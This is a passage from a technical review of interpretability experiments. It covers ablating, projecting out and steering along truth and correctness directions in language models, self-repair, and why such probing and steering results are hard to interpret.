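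Ablating 16 features that ranked highly in both lists changed the answer for 13% of statements, and ablating 54 changed it for 27%. Ablating features that ranked highly only for the probe changed 6% of answers, and ablating random features changed 1%. The model still answered "True" or "False" every time. The difference between shared and probe-only features was smaller when the researchers chose features using half of the statements and tested them on the other half. Ablating shared features then changed 12.2% of answers, and ablating probe-only features changed 8.5%.

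These changes did not make the model more honest. In a test with 800 statements, ablating 16 shared features changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 the other way, and accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. The imbalance arose partly because the model had originally answered "True" to 710 of the statements, but the ablation also changed a larger share of its "True" answers (about 12%) than of its "False" answers (about 4%).

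It is also unclear whether the ablation removed information about truth or only made the model less likely to answer "True". If half of the statements were true, the published totals imply that the model answered "False" to 84 true statements and 6 false ones before the ablation, and to 154 true statements and 18 false ones afterwards. The odds of a "False" answer rose by a factor of about 2.4 for true statements and 3.1 for false ones. Losing a truth signal should make the answers to true and false statements more alike, but both shifted towards "False" by a similar amount. This looks more like the bias that monkeys showed after LIP inactivation than a loss of sensitivity, although the model gave few "False" answers to false statements.

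Projecting out the whole truth direction changed 18.1% of answers, so the direction did affect behaviour, despite the paper's title. The probe's weights were a poor guide to which features produced this effect because they ignore how active each feature is. A feature that matches the probe closely but is almost never active contributes little to the truth signal. When Tiwari and colleagues chose 16 features based on both match and activity, ablating them changed 17.6% of answers, almost as many as removing the entire direction.

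Hayne, Suresh and colleagues (2022), in *Much Easier Said than Done*, found something similar in four image-recognition networks. The units that probes identified as important were only weakly related to those whose ablation hurt performance. A group's selectivity and average activity together better predicted how much ablating it would hurt performance.

Ablating features, unlike projecting out a direction, can also miss a signal that lies in the part of the activations the autoencoder leaves out. Tiwari and colleagues tried the same method on a probe that detects cheating in computer code and found that the features preserved only 26% of the probe's signal. Ablating them barely changed the probe's judgments of the real activations, so finding no effect on the model's behaviour would have been little evidence that the model did not use the signal.

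### False premises in Minerva-7B

In *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked*, Davide and Collovà (2026) compared removing a truth probe's direction with removing the direction of a single word. They gave Minerva-7B, an Italian-English language model, 125 prompts containing false claims. The model usually corrected a claim when the prompt asserted it and asked for the truth. But it often accepted a false claim built into a question, such as "In what year did Newton publish his theory of relativity?"

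In 25 of the 29 cases where the model accepted the falsehood, a method that translates activations into words found the true answer among the ten words most strongly present in later layers. The researchers then removed the direction for the false word ("Newton", in this example) from layers 19 to 29. Human annotators who did not know which direction had been removed judged that the model now gave the true answer in 11 of the 25 cases and a worse answer in 3. Removing a random direction or the direction for the true word corrected no answers.

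The researchers also trained a probe on 640 other prompts to tell true premises from false ones. Removing the probe's direction from the same layers changed only 3 of the 25 outputs and restored no true answers. Davide and Collovà conclude that the probe found a real representation that does not control what the model says.

The experiment does not establish this. If the model uses the probe's signal to notice false premises, removing the signal should make it accept more falsehoods, and there is no reason to expect it to correct the ones it has already accepted. A better test would remove the signal on the 96 prompts where the model made no mistake and check whether it then makes one. Removing a false word is also a different kind of intervention, because it directly stops the model from saying that word and lets the next most likely answer replace it.

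The choice of layers also weakened the test. The probe was most accurate at layer 10 (77%) but only about 61% accurate in the layers where the researchers removed its direction. If the model had used the signal around layer 10, removing it from layer 19 onwards would have been too late. The sample had only 25 cases, and 18 of them came from the same style of question.

### Self-repair

Removing something a model uses can have little effect if later components make up for the loss. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured this by ablating individual attention heads. A head's direct effect is the amount its output adds to the correct next token's logit without passing through any later component. If a head directly adds 0.5 but ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the rest of the model has repaired 0.3.

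Self-repair occurred in models of several families and sizes, on ordinary text. It was rarely complete and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes the correct answer became more likely after the ablation.

Some of this repair is a side effect of normalisation, in which the model divides the residual stream by a factor proportional to its length. Removing a head's output usually makes the stream shorter, so the division leaves everything else larger. If *S* and *S*′ are the factors before and after the ablation, and no other component reacts,

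change in logit = (*S*/*S*′ − 1) × original logit − (*S*/*S*′) × direct effect

If the original logit is 10, the direct effect is 0.5, and the factor falls so that *S*/*S*′ = 1.02, the logit changes by 0.2 − 0.51 = −0.31. The 2% change in scale therefore offsets almost 40% of the 0.5 loss. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling explains up to about 30% of self-repair on average.

Other repair comes from neurons that normally cancel part of what an earlier component writes. If a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, ablating the head also stops the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3. Later heads may also do a task when an earlier head has not done it. Rushing and Nanda consider this more speculative, but earlier work found backup heads that copy a name into the answer when researchers ablate the heads that usually do so.

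Compensation in brains can involve learning, as it probably did when monkeys recovered from LIP inactivation over a few hundred trials. A language model's weights stay fixed during these experiments, so it learns nothing from repeated trials. Self-repair happens within a single run, more like the compensation in MT, which reduced the effect of silencing within a fraction of a second. It can still hide the effect of removing a signal the model uses, so a null result is as ambiguous in a model as in a brain.

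Researchers have more ways to resolve the ambiguity in a model. They can ablate the head again while holding later components at their outputs from the intact run, which measures what the head contributes when nothing compensates. They can also freeze the normalisation factor to measure how much of the repair comes from rescaling. These experiments concern attention heads, and it is less clear how strongly models repair the loss of a truth direction.

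### Interpreting a change or a null result

If removing a direction changes a model's behaviour, something along that direction matters, but several signals can share a direction. Ding and Zhang (2026), in *Causal Tongue-Tie*, gave Qwen2.5-7B pairs of questions that swapped cause and effect, and found the main direction along which its activations differed within each pair. Projecting out this direction reduced the difference between the model's outputs for the two questions by 96%, while projecting out a random direction had almost no effect. They take this as evidence that the model uses the direction to compare the questions. However, erasing linearly decodable information about the correct answer with LEACE reduced the difference by only 22%. Much of the larger effect may therefore have come from other differences between the paired questions.

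The most informative measure of the effect of removing a truth signal is how much the gap narrows between the model's answers to true and false statements. Overall accuracy and the number of changed answers can hide this effect, because a shift towards answering "False" affects both.

A broad measure can also hide a real effect. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) found that ablating a single unit in an image network could greatly reduce accuracy for particular categories. For example, removing a unit that responded to beds made the network much worse at recognising bedrooms and hotel rooms. Such a loss could easily go unnoticed in an average over hundreds of categories. Researchers who remove a truth direction should likewise measure the effect on each topic separately, and check the probabilities of the answers as well as the answers.

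If none of these measures changes, a new probe can test whether the signal is gone. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, points out that even if it is, redundant representations or other pathways may preserve the behaviour. Removing several candidate signals together can test for this, but larger removals are more likely to disrupt the model in other ways. A well-checked null result can establish only that the model can give the same answers to those prompts without the signal at those layers, so the intact model may still use it.

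## Steering language models along truth directions

Instead of removing a signal, researchers can push it up or down and check whether the model's answers follow. During a run, they add a vector to the activation *h*:

*h*′ = *h* + *αv*

Activation steering adds *αv* to a model's activations, where *v* is a direction and *α* sets the size of the push. A negative *α* pushes the opposite way. The technique is the counterpart of stimulating neurons with a weak current. If a model uses a truth direction to judge statements, pushing a false statement's activation along it should make the model call the statement true. This works almost perfectly in some experiments, but in others researchers have pushed along directions that carry a decodable signal and found no useful change.

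### Making a model misjudge statements

Marks and Tegmark first looked for where LLaMA-2-13B might represent whether a statement is true. They gave it two statements about cities, each labelled TRUE or FALSE, followed by the false statement that Chicago is in Canada, and measured how much more likely the model was to output TRUE than FALSE as the next label. They then repeated the run many times, each time replacing one activation with its value from a run in which Toronto replaced Chicago, making the statement true. This made TRUE more likely in three places: the city's name, the end of the statement, and the end of the prompt. The activations at the name probably identify the city, and those at the end of the prompt already contain the answer. Marks and Tegmark therefore steered at the end of the statement, on its last word and the full stop.

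They took truth directions from statements about cities or numbers and tested them on statements about Spanish words, such as the false claim that "fruta" means "goat". A direction that carried only geographical information would be unlikely to work there. They scaled each direction so that, according to its own probe, adding it once would turn the average false statement into the average true one. To measure the effect on false statements, they used the gap *d* between the model's probabilities for TRUE and FALSE:

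effect = (*d* after steering − *d* before steering) / (*d* for true statements − *d* before steering)

Suppose *d* averages 0.8 for true statements and −0.6 for false ones, a gap of 1.4. If steering raises the average for false statements to 0.59, an increase of 1.19, the effect is 1.19/1.4, or 0.85. An effect of 1 means the steered model labels false statements TRUE as confidently as it labels true statements without steering. Marks and Tegmark also subtracted the direction from true statements and measured the change towards FALSE in the same way.

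They compared the mean difference with the weights of a probe trained by logistic regression, the usual method for true-or-false labels. These are the results for LLaMA-2-13B:

| Source of the direction | Logistic, false to true | Logistic, true to false | Mean difference, false to true | Mean difference, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| Cities, with negations | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.85 | 0.97 |
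| "Larger than" | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.26 | 0.53 |
| Likely and unlikely text | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.70 | 0.54 |

The best direction produced 85% and 97% of the full effect. Bayat Makou, Böge and colleagues (2026), in *MURANO*, repeated this part of the experiment with their own software and got 88% and 98%. A programming error is therefore unlikely to explain the effect. However, they used the same model and the same kinds of statement, so their results do not show that other models behave the same way.

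A probe's accuracy was a poor guide to how well its direction steered the model. The logistic and mean-difference probes classified the Spanish statements about equally well, but the logistic directions had much less effect. Adding "smaller than" statements to the number comparisons used for training made the probes more accurate on the Spanish statements but made steering worse. In the larger LLaMA-2-70B, the two methods had more similar effects. When trained on statements about cities and their negations, the logistic direction had effects of 0.61 and 1.00, compared with 0.81 and 0.95 for the mean-difference direction.

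For the directions in the last row of the table, Marks and Tegmark used text that makes no factual claims and ends with either the word the model ranked most likely or the one it ranked hundredth. Probes trained on this text did worse than chance on some sets of true and false statements, but the mean difference between the two kinds of text steered the model's judgments fairly well. True statements about Spanish words are also much more probable as text than false ones (a correlation of 0.95), so the model's judgments may have depended partly on probability. The directions from cities and their negations worked better, which suggests that truth also contributed. Steering the model's judgments of negated translations, for which probability and truth have a strong negative correlation, would separate the two better.

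### Effects on later statements

A model might also use the truth of one statement to evaluate another. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues tested this in Llama-2-13B with school science questions (*Truth-value judgment in language models*, 2025). In their prompts, they first labelled a premise as correct (for example, that December falls in New York's winter) and then gave a conclusion (that New York's shortest days are in December). They pushed the premise's activations along a truth direction, from true towards false, and measured where the conclusion's activation then lay along that direction.

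Conclusions that the premise supported moved towards false, and conclusions that it contradicted moved towards true. If the model had just copied the added vector forward, both kinds of conclusion should have moved the same way. This is good evidence that the model's processing of the conclusion depends on something along this direction at the premise. As in the experiment on Spanish words, the logistic direction had less effect than the mean-difference direction.

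The effects were small, with the largest lowering the probe's probability that a supported conclusion was true by only about ten percentage points. In the smaller Llama-2-7B, changing the premise's label in the text from "correct" to "incorrect" lowered this probability from 86% to 52%. The two models may differ, but the comparison suggests that much of a premise's influence affects the conclusion in other ways, such as through attention to the premise's words.

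Schouten and colleagues also measured the effect of steering using the truth direction rather than the model's output. They found a causal link between two internal signals, but the signal at the conclusion might still have no effect on the model's answers. Their result fits the proposal by Ravfogel and colleagues that models track the truth of earlier text because doing so helps predict what follows. Confirming this would require checking whether steering also changes the words the model predicts.

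The direction also responded to things other than logical support. In Llama-2-7B, for the mean-difference probe trained with premises in the text, a premise of random letters shifted the output about half as much as a real premise did. For probes trained without premises, random letters had roughly two-thirds or more of the effect of a real premise, depending on the method.

### Why the best probe may steer badly

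The most accurate probe subtracts noise, so its weights can differ greatly from the direction along which true and false statements differ on average. Sadeghi and Becker studied how much this matters for steering by constructing a series of directions between the two:

*w* ∝ (Σ + *λI*)⁻¹Δ*μ*

Here Δ*μ* is again the mean difference, Σ is the covariance within each class, and *I* is the identity matrix. When *λ* is zero, *w* is the discriminant direction, and as *λ* grows, *w* turns towards the mean difference. In the earlier example of two entries with correlated noise, the mean difference is (1, 0) and the discriminant direction is (1, −0.8). Setting *λ* to 1 gives the direction (1, −0.4), and setting it to 9 gives (1, −0.08).

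They tested these directions on truthfulness and sentiment in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. For truthfulness, they measured how much steering raised the probability of the true answer to a TruthfulQA question relative to the most probable false one. Because stronger steering can have more effect simply by disrupting the model more, they compared directions at steering strengths that changed the model's predictions on unrelated sentences by the same average amount.

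The best probes had AUROCs between 0.96 and 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the mean difference. But when used to steer towards truthfulness, the best probe's direction had only 21% to 64% of the effect of the mean difference, depending on the model. No other direction in the series was clearly better than the mean difference for steering.

Sadeghi and Becker repeated the comparison at ten layers in each model, for a total of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. In 59 of them, the best directions for steering were at the same point in the series as the best probes or closer to the mean difference. The 59 include ties, so this result is weaker than 59 wins for the mean difference. For positive and negative text, the best probe steered about as well as the mean difference, and a direction between them steered 27–56% better than the mean difference. That advantage shrank or disappeared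 when the researchers matched the texts they used for probing and steering.

These results also suggest that the models don't extract truth from their activations in the same way as the best probe. Suppose that later layers take a weighted sum of the activation's entries with weights *r*. Adding *v* changes the sum by *r* · *v*, so for a push of fixed length, the most effective direction is *r* itself. If a model used the weights (1, −0.8), a push of length 1 along that direction would change the sum by 1.28, and a push of length 1 along the mean difference would change it by only 1. However, the models responded much more to the mean difference. The evidence is tentative, because the experiment equalised side effects rather than lengths, and a direction with large side effects received a weaker push.

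### Probes that rely on noise

A probe's weights can also lie almost entirely along directions that have no effect on the model. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, studied this with people's years of birth rather than with truth. They trained linear regression probes on Llama-2-7B's activations at the end of 8,000 names. To analyse the probes, they divided the activations into principal components, which are directions along which the activations vary independently of one another, in the sense that their values are uncorrelated. The probe's weight on each component is

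*w* = cov / (*σ*² + *λ*/*n*)

Here cov is the covariance between the component and the birth year, *σ*² is the component's variance, and *n* is the number of examples. Regularisation penalises large weights during training, and *λ* sets the strength of the penalty.

In a finite sample, even a component unrelated to birth year will have a small covariance with it by chance. Without a penalty, the probe divides this covariance by the component's variance, *σ*², which can be tiny. Suppose the researchers scale birth year to have a variance of 1, and an unrelated component has a standard deviation of 0.01. With 8,000 names, its chance covariance will typically be about 0.00011. Dividing by 0.0001 gives a weight of about 1.1. A component that tracks birth year might have a standard deviation of 2 and a covariance of 0.5, which gives a weight of only 0.125. The unrelated component therefore gets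 about nine times as much weight. Setting *λ* = 10,000 adds 1.25 to each denominator, and the weights become about 0.0001 and 0.095.

Emneby and colleagues tested the directions with an interchange intervention. They ran the model on a name followed by "was born in 19", but replaced the activation's value along the chosen direction with its value for another person. If the first person was born in the 1920s and the second in the 1980s, a direction that carries birth year should move the model's prediction from the 1920s towards the 1980s. They measured the average squared distance, in decades, between the model's prediction and the second person's decade of birth:

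| Direction | Average squared error | Typical error in decades |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 13.7 | 3.7 |
| Probe without regularisation | 13.7 | 3.7 |
| Probe with regularisation | 7.1 | 2.7 |
| Direction trained on the interventions | 6.4 | 2.5 |

The unregularised probe had no effect, although it predicted birth year best on the names used to train it. The regularised probe worked nearly as well as a direction trained to make the interventions succeed. Even that direction gave only partial control over the model's answer.

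The regularised probe was more accurate on names held out from training, so an ordinary test would have revealed the problem here, but such a test is not always enough. In a small transformer trained on artificial sequences, the probe without regularisation had about a tenth of the regularised probe's squared error on held-out sequences, but steering with it had almost no effect. Nearly all of its weight was on a component that barely varied.

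For a true-or-false label, each component's covariance with the label is proportional to its part of the mean difference. Very strong regularisation therefore turns a regression probe towards the mean difference, the end of the series that worked best for truthfulness. For birth year, though, too much regularisation made steering worse again. Emneby and colleagues chose the regularisation strength by testing interventions, which is possible only when researchers know how the model should respond. Their theory is for linear regression, but most truth probes use logistic regression.

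### Attempts to steer towards correct answers

Several researchers have instead decoded whether a model's own answer is correct and then pushed the model towards "correct", hoping it would make fewer mistakes.

*Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (Liu, 2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B on multiple-choice medical questions. The model answered each training question ten times, writing out its reasoning. The study focused on wrong answers to questions that the model got right at least 60% of the time, since it could evidently avoid these mistakes. A probe distinguished these wrong answers from correct ones with 81.5% accuracy. A probe for distinguishing them from other wrong answers was only 71.6% accurate, while always guessing the more common kind would have been 66.7% accurate.

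Liu tried 29 ways of steering, using mean differences, probe weights, several layers at once and combinations of directions. None reliably improved accuracy on 1,273 test questions. One of the main methods, which matched the steering direction to the type of failure detected, changed accuracy by −0.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval −2.8 to +2.4). Steering every answer along a direction shared by all types of failure lowered accuracy by 12.1 points. The model could often produce the correct answer, since taking a majority vote over ten attempts raised accuracy by 7.4 points.

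The same code could steer refusals, so the steering code did not cause the failure. In three conditions that Liu examined more closely, steering changed between 38% and 56% of the answers, but it also made the model favour one of the multiple-choice options. Removing the direction for avoidable mistakes lowered accuracy by 3.6 points, while removing random directions raised it by 0.3 points on average. Something along the direction therefore seems to contribute to the model's answers. It might be the decoded signal or another computation that shares the direction.

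*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) compared two directions in Qwen3-1.7B, both from probes on the activation just before the first word of the answer. One separated questions the model would refuse from questions it would answer wrongly, and the other separated questions it would answer correctly from the rest.

On 30 questions that the model normally answered wrongly, adding a vector along the refusal direction raised the share of answers that began with words typical of a refusal from 10% to 97%. The vector was 0.9 times as long as a typical activation. But only 30% of the answers were refusals, because the model often went on to answer the question anyway. Forcing the model to begin with the same words, without changing its activations, led to about the same share of refusals, so the direction seems to work by selecting the first word. Adding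 a vector in the opposite direction made the model attempt most questions that it normally refused, but nearly all its attempts were wrong.

Steering along the correctness direction gave no comparable control. It changed few answers, and steering in opposite directions had similar effects. The probe may have been part of the problem, because it was only 2.4 percentage points more accurate than a classifier that used simple features of the question, such as its wording and expected difficulty. For refusals, the activations added 7.4 points. The correctness probe may have mainly detected how difficult a question was, in which case its direction held little information about the model's own answer for steering to change.

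In *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026) found a much clearer signal. They trained a model with only 3 million parameters to combine six numbers with arithmetic to reach a target. The model wrote down each step and could backtrack from dead ends. Given 3, 6, 10, 10, 50 and 75 and a target of 425, for example, it might try 6 × 75 = 450, backtrack, and then find 10 × 50 − 75 = 425. Probes predicted whether the final answer would be correct with an AUROC above chance early in the solution and about 0.94 by the end.

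The researchers built steering directions from probes and mean differences, and also optimised vectors directly to make the model more likely to write a correct final answer. They varied the position, layer, model component and strength of the steering, but found no consistent improvement. In tests on 256 puzzles that varied the number of attention heads steered, no setting corrected more than five answers. The mean difference corrected five and made four correct answers wrong, while an optimised vector corrected five and made three wrong. More frequent steering changed more answers, but mostly for the worse.

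### Judging an answer and finding one

The successful experiments mostly changed judgments about an answer that was already in the text. Marks and Tegmark changed which label the model gave to a complete statement, and Sadeghi and Becker changed how probable the model judged the supplied answers to be. In the failed experiments, the model had to find the correct answer itself.

A correctness signal might affect a model's confidence or whether it checks its work, but it doesn't contain the missing answer. Pushing the signal towards "correct" after a wrong calculation could even stop the model from going back to fix it. A correctness signal can therefore be causally used even if pushing it towards "correct" never improves an answer.

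A fixed vector is also poorly suited to finding answers. Adding the same vector can make a model favour the word TRUE for every false statement, but the correct move in a number puzzle depends on the numbers. This may explain why even the optimised vectors failed. The birth-year experiment could change the content of an answer because its direction carried that content, and because the researchers took a different value from each person instead of adding the same vector every time.

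Sadeghi and Becker found a similar limit when they steered models towards "I don't know" on 4,000 factual questions. Steering raised the rate at which a model declined to answer by 18–44 percentage points when its wrong answers varied between attempts, but by only 2–5 points when it kept giving the same wrong answer. Of the questions that a model had answered wrongly at first but correctly on another attempt, steering corrected 3–11%, depending on the model, while a random direction corrected 6–9%. Steering could therefore make an uncertain model decline to answer, but it did little to help the model find the correct answer.

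At least one failure came from the choice of direction rather than from this difference between judging and finding. In LLaMA-2-13B, directions found by logistic regression had little effect on judgments of true and false, even though the mean difference worked well on the same task.

### Layer and dose

Steering, like removing a direction, can come too late if the model has already used the signal. It can also come too early. On the medical questions, the probe that separated avoidable mistakes from other mistakes was 71.6% accurate at the end of the answer, but a similar probe at the end of the question was only 54.4% accurate, where chance is 50%. Most of the signal therefore developed while the model was writing, and a direction measured at the end of the answer may not have had the same role earlier. Liu also tried steering with directions taken from the end of the question, without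 success.

Intervening at the layer with the most accurate probe can be misleading, because a signal may be easiest to decode after the model has finished using it. Emneby and colleagues reduced this problem by testing interventions at many layers and choosing the layer where the interventions worked best.

A signal that the model uses may appear to have no effect if the added vector is too short, while almost any vector can change the output if it is too long. Kazei found that random directions had little effect when the added vector was shorter than a typical activation, but one of them stopped some refusals when the vector was longer. A random vector of the same length is therefore a useful control, although two vectors of equal length can still disrupt the model by different amounts. Sadeghi and Becker partly addressed this by comparing vectors at strengths that had the same effect on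 unrelated text.

Steering additions at several layers can also add up. In LLaMA-2-13B, the researchers added the full mean difference at every layer from 8 to 14. These additions accumulate in the residual stream, so the total shift may have been several times the usual gap between true and false statements. Interchange interventions avoid this by using only values that occur naturally along the chosen direction, although those values may still be unusual in combination with the rest of the activation.

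### When a failure counts against use

If steering along one direction fails but steering along another direction for the same information works at the same place in the network, the failure is evidence only against the probe that found the first direction. The birth-year experiment is an example, because earlier research had already found a direction in Llama-2-7B that changed the model's answers about birth years. If the researchers had tried only the probe without regularisation, they might have concluded that the model did not use its information about birth years.

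Some steering failures, such as those that could be due to the floor effect in Jayabahu's game, are weak evidence about either the probe or the model. In the experiments on correctness, the researchers checked whether steering improved the answers, which a correctness signal may be unable to do. The number puzzles would allow a more direct test. Researchers could push a signal for "this can still reach the target" towards "dead end" and check whether the model backtracks more often. If the model uses the signal to decide when to backtrack, it should backtrack more often even when its current path can still reach the target.

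When steering along a truth direction fails to produce a specific predicted change in behaviour, that is evidence against the model using the direction, provided the test was sound. Researchers would need to show that the behaviour could have changed and that another vector could change it at the same layer and a similar strength. They would also need to try more than one way of finding the direction, including the mean difference and training on interventions. Nwadike and colleagues came closest to such a test by searching widely over directions and places in the network, but they mostly measured whether steering made the model better at solving puzzles.

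Even then, the model might rely mostly on another copy of the signal. Pushing all the copies in the same direction would test this. Marks and Tegmark did something similar when they steered two positions across several layers, which may be one reason their experiment worked so well.

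## Why a successful steering result does not show natural use

Successful steering along a truth direction, as in Marks and Tegmark's work, shows that later layers respond to the added vector, but the model's own truth signal might not affect those layers. Brain stimulation has the same weakness, because a current can reach the wrong neurons, produce a firing pattern that never occurs naturally, or act through a connection that the animal doesn't use in the task. Each problem has a counterpart in language models, where researchers can measure it more directly.

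### The size of the push

In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) compared steering vectors with the changes a model makes by itself. They gave a model ten worked examples of a task, such as English words with their Spanish translations, followed by a new word. In a second version of the prompt, they shuffled the answers, so that "dog" might appear with the Spanish for "cat". This prompt contained the same words but no longer demonstrated the task. To build the steering vector, the researchers found the attention heads that did most to restore correct answers on shuffled prompts, and averaged those heads' outputs over 45 correct prompts.

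They tested Llama-3.1-8B on translation and Qwen2.5-7B on turning present-tense verbs into the past tense, with 64 new shuffled prompts each. They measured how far each intervention moved the model towards the right answer and away from a wrong one. A score of 1 is the effect of replacing the final token's activation with its value from the correct prompt at the chosen layer and at every later layer. That replacement made both models favour the right answer on every prompt. The other interventions changed only the chosen layer:

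| Intervention at one layer | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Steering vector, full size | 0.544 | 0.824 |
| Steering vector, size of the natural change | 0.007 | 0.017 |
| Activation from the correct prompt | 0.014 | −0.015 |
| Direction of the natural change, size of the steering vector | 0.612 | −0.101 |
| Average natural change, size of the steering vector | 0.613 | 0.085 |
| Vector for another task, same size | 0.665 | −0.028 |
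| Random vector, same size | 0.175 | −0.316 |

The steering vector was 77 times as long as the typical difference between the two prompts' activations in Qwen, and 26 times as long in Llama. When scaled down to the length of that difference, it had almost no effect. The real activation from the correct prompt also had almost no effect, so the steering vector cannot have worked by recreating that activation.

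The models may still use a task signal of their own. The replacement changed only the final token, and later attention steps could still read the shuffled examples. The normal signal may reach the final token at a later layer or build up over several layers. Shih and colleagues also chose a task and layer for each model where steering worked well, so these ratios may not be typical. Marks and Tegmark used vectors much closer to natural size at each layer, but added them at several layers in a row.

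Even comparing two steering results requires measuring steering strength on a common scale. Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, steered Qwen3 models of different sizes towards concepts such as Paris. With the usual fixed multiplier, steering appeared to work better in larger models. But the same multiplier produced a push that ranged from 12% to 27% of the activation's length across models. After the researchers scaled the push to the activation's length and chose the layer and strength using a separate set of concepts, steering still worked in every model, with no clear trend by model size. The effect rose with strength up to a point, then fell as the push disrupted the model's output.

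### Other directions and other labels

The last four rows of the table test whether the effect depended on the vector's direction or only on its size. In Llama, no other direction scored above 0.085, so among the directions tested, the effect was specific to the steering vector. In Qwen, three of the other directions worked at least as well as the steering vector, including one made for a different task. Testing only the steering vector and a random one would have made the effect look specific in Qwen too.

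A steering effect that is specific to one direction still does not prove that the network naturally uses that direction. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) compared mean-difference vectors with random vectors of the same length, with vectors computed from shuffled labels, and with vectors that disrupted unrelated text by the same amount. Across 109 combinations of settings, the mean-difference vectors had an average effect of 0.124, while all three kinds of control had effects close to zero. The paper concludes that the effect is specific to the learned direction, but it does not conclude that this is the only direction that represents the behaviour.

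Changing the output labels tests whether a vector carries the meaning of an answer or just favours a word. Shih and colleagues assigned the right answer to one of two arbitrary labels, then swapped them. Let *g*₀ be how far steering moves the model towards label 0 when label 0 is right, and *g*₁ how far it moves the model towards label 0 when label 1 is right. Then

*S* = (*g*₀ − *g*₁)/2  and  *T* = (*g*₀ + *g*₁)/2

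A pure signal for the right answer might give *g*₀ = 1 and *g*₁ = −1, so that *S* = 1 and *T* = 0, whereas a pure bias towards label 0 would give *S* = 0 and *T* = 1. In Qwen, *S* was −0.32 and *T* was −1.09, so most of the effect was a bias towards label 1, whatever that label meant. In Llama, *S* was −0.25 and *T* was 0.23. Because *S* was negative in both models, steering pushed them slightly towards the wrong answer, even though Qwen had followed the assigned labels 93% of the time without steering and Llama 70%.

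Marks and Tegmark always used the labels TRUE and FALSE. Their vectors might have changed how the model judged a statement, or made it more likely to write TRUE after that statement for some other reason. Repeating the experiment with swapped labels would help separate these explanations.

### Vectors that work in reverse

A direction can detect a concept well and still suppress it when added to a model's activations. In *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors*, Torop, Masoomi and Dy (2026) found such directions in the outputs of individual attention heads, in three models and for five concepts. They used the responses of later heads to identify these directions and then reversed their signs, which improved steering in 27 of 30 experiments.

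Steering with a signal may have the opposite effect from what the signal indicates, possibly because some attention heads counteract what they detect. A radiator that has just come on is a good sign that the room is cold, but turning it up makes the room warmer. If researchers try both signs and keep the one that works, they may credit a signal with the opposite of its normal effect. Evidence of natural use should include showing that the sign of the steering effect matches what the signal indicates on ordinary text.

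A steering vector can contain parts with opposing effects. Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026), in *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, analysed mean-difference vectors for four behaviours, including refusal and positive sentiment, in three models. They identified the 15 directions in which the model's response curves most sharply as the vector changes. The part of the vector in these directions held only 1–5% of its squared length. But when they steered with that part alone, the model favoured the unwanted first word over the wanted one on 53–100% of inputs, depending on the condition. These figures may include inputs on which the model already favoured the unwanted word before steering. Removing that part turned the vector by less than 14 degrees, yet improved the generated text in all 25 conditions tested.

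### Return towards natural activations

Jazayeri and Afraz warned that stimulation can push a brain into states it never normally enters. In a model, researchers can trace how the later layers transform an unusual activation.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, found that small changes to the residual stream often have little effect, though changes along the direction of a single feature have more effect than changes along a mixture of two. This makes some null results harder to interpret. When Jayabahu steered with vectors up to 8.6% as long as a typical activation, the rate of truthful answers to rivals did not change consistently. Later layers may have reduced the effect of the steering.

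Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, mapped this tolerance by moving activations in a circle, which changes their direction but not their length, and running each point through later layers. Points near an activation from real text stayed relatively close together, while points in a region between two such activations spread apart. The researchers describe the result as a set of basins, like valleys separated by ridges. Artificial activations at first grew or shrank abnormally from one layer to the next, then gradually behaved more like natural ones.

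On this account, steering works by moving an activation over a ridge from one basin into another. In Llama 3 8B Instruct, activations from refusals and from helpful answers lay in separate basins. When the researchers pushed only the first token of a reply into the refusal basin, the later tokens fell into it without further steering, and the model refused to explain why the sky is blue. The researchers also steered English text towards Chinese, adjusting the strength for each token so that it landed in the next basin. With this method, the model's top choice on unfamiliar web text was Chinese 77.9% of the time, compared with 74.8% for the best fixed strength.

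If later layers return a steered activation to a natural state, the model's subsequent behaviour may indicate what it normally does in that state. But that behaviour doesn't show what normally causes the state. Steering can move an activation into a region from which later layers produce a refusal, even if the model's unsteered refusals depend on something other than the steered direction.

Shih and colleagues found no sign that their large vectors turned quickly into an ordinary task state. They added a vector at one layer and subtracted it at a later one. If the layers in between had already produced a lasting task signal, the effect should have survived the subtraction. In all 14 cases, subtracting the vector removed the task-specific effect unless it was done late, at around layers 22–24 in Qwen and 18–25 in Llama. One weakness of the test is that if the model had already cancelled the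 vector, subtracting it would have added an equally large vector in the opposite direction.

A model can also correct itself partway through a steered answer. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) collected 146 cases in which Llama-3.3-70B drifted off topic under steering, wrote something like "Wait, that's not right", and returned to the question. Scoring only the first few words of such answers would overstate the effect of steering.

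### Straight lines through curved data

Steering an activation in a straight line can also take it outside the natural range partway along. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" The average activations for the seven answers formed a loop in the order of the week. If the loop were a perfect circle of radius 1, the midpoint of a straight line from Monday to Thursday would be only 0.22 from the centre, far from the average activation for any day.

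When the researchers moved the activation around the loop, the model's answer passed through the days in order. When they moved it along the straight line, the answer jumped between non-adjacent days, and in some tasks unrelated words became more likely than any of the expected answers. The researchers also scored how far the outputs were from those the model normally produces. Over four tasks with days, months, letters and ages, the scores for straight lines were about 2.8 times as high as those for curved paths.

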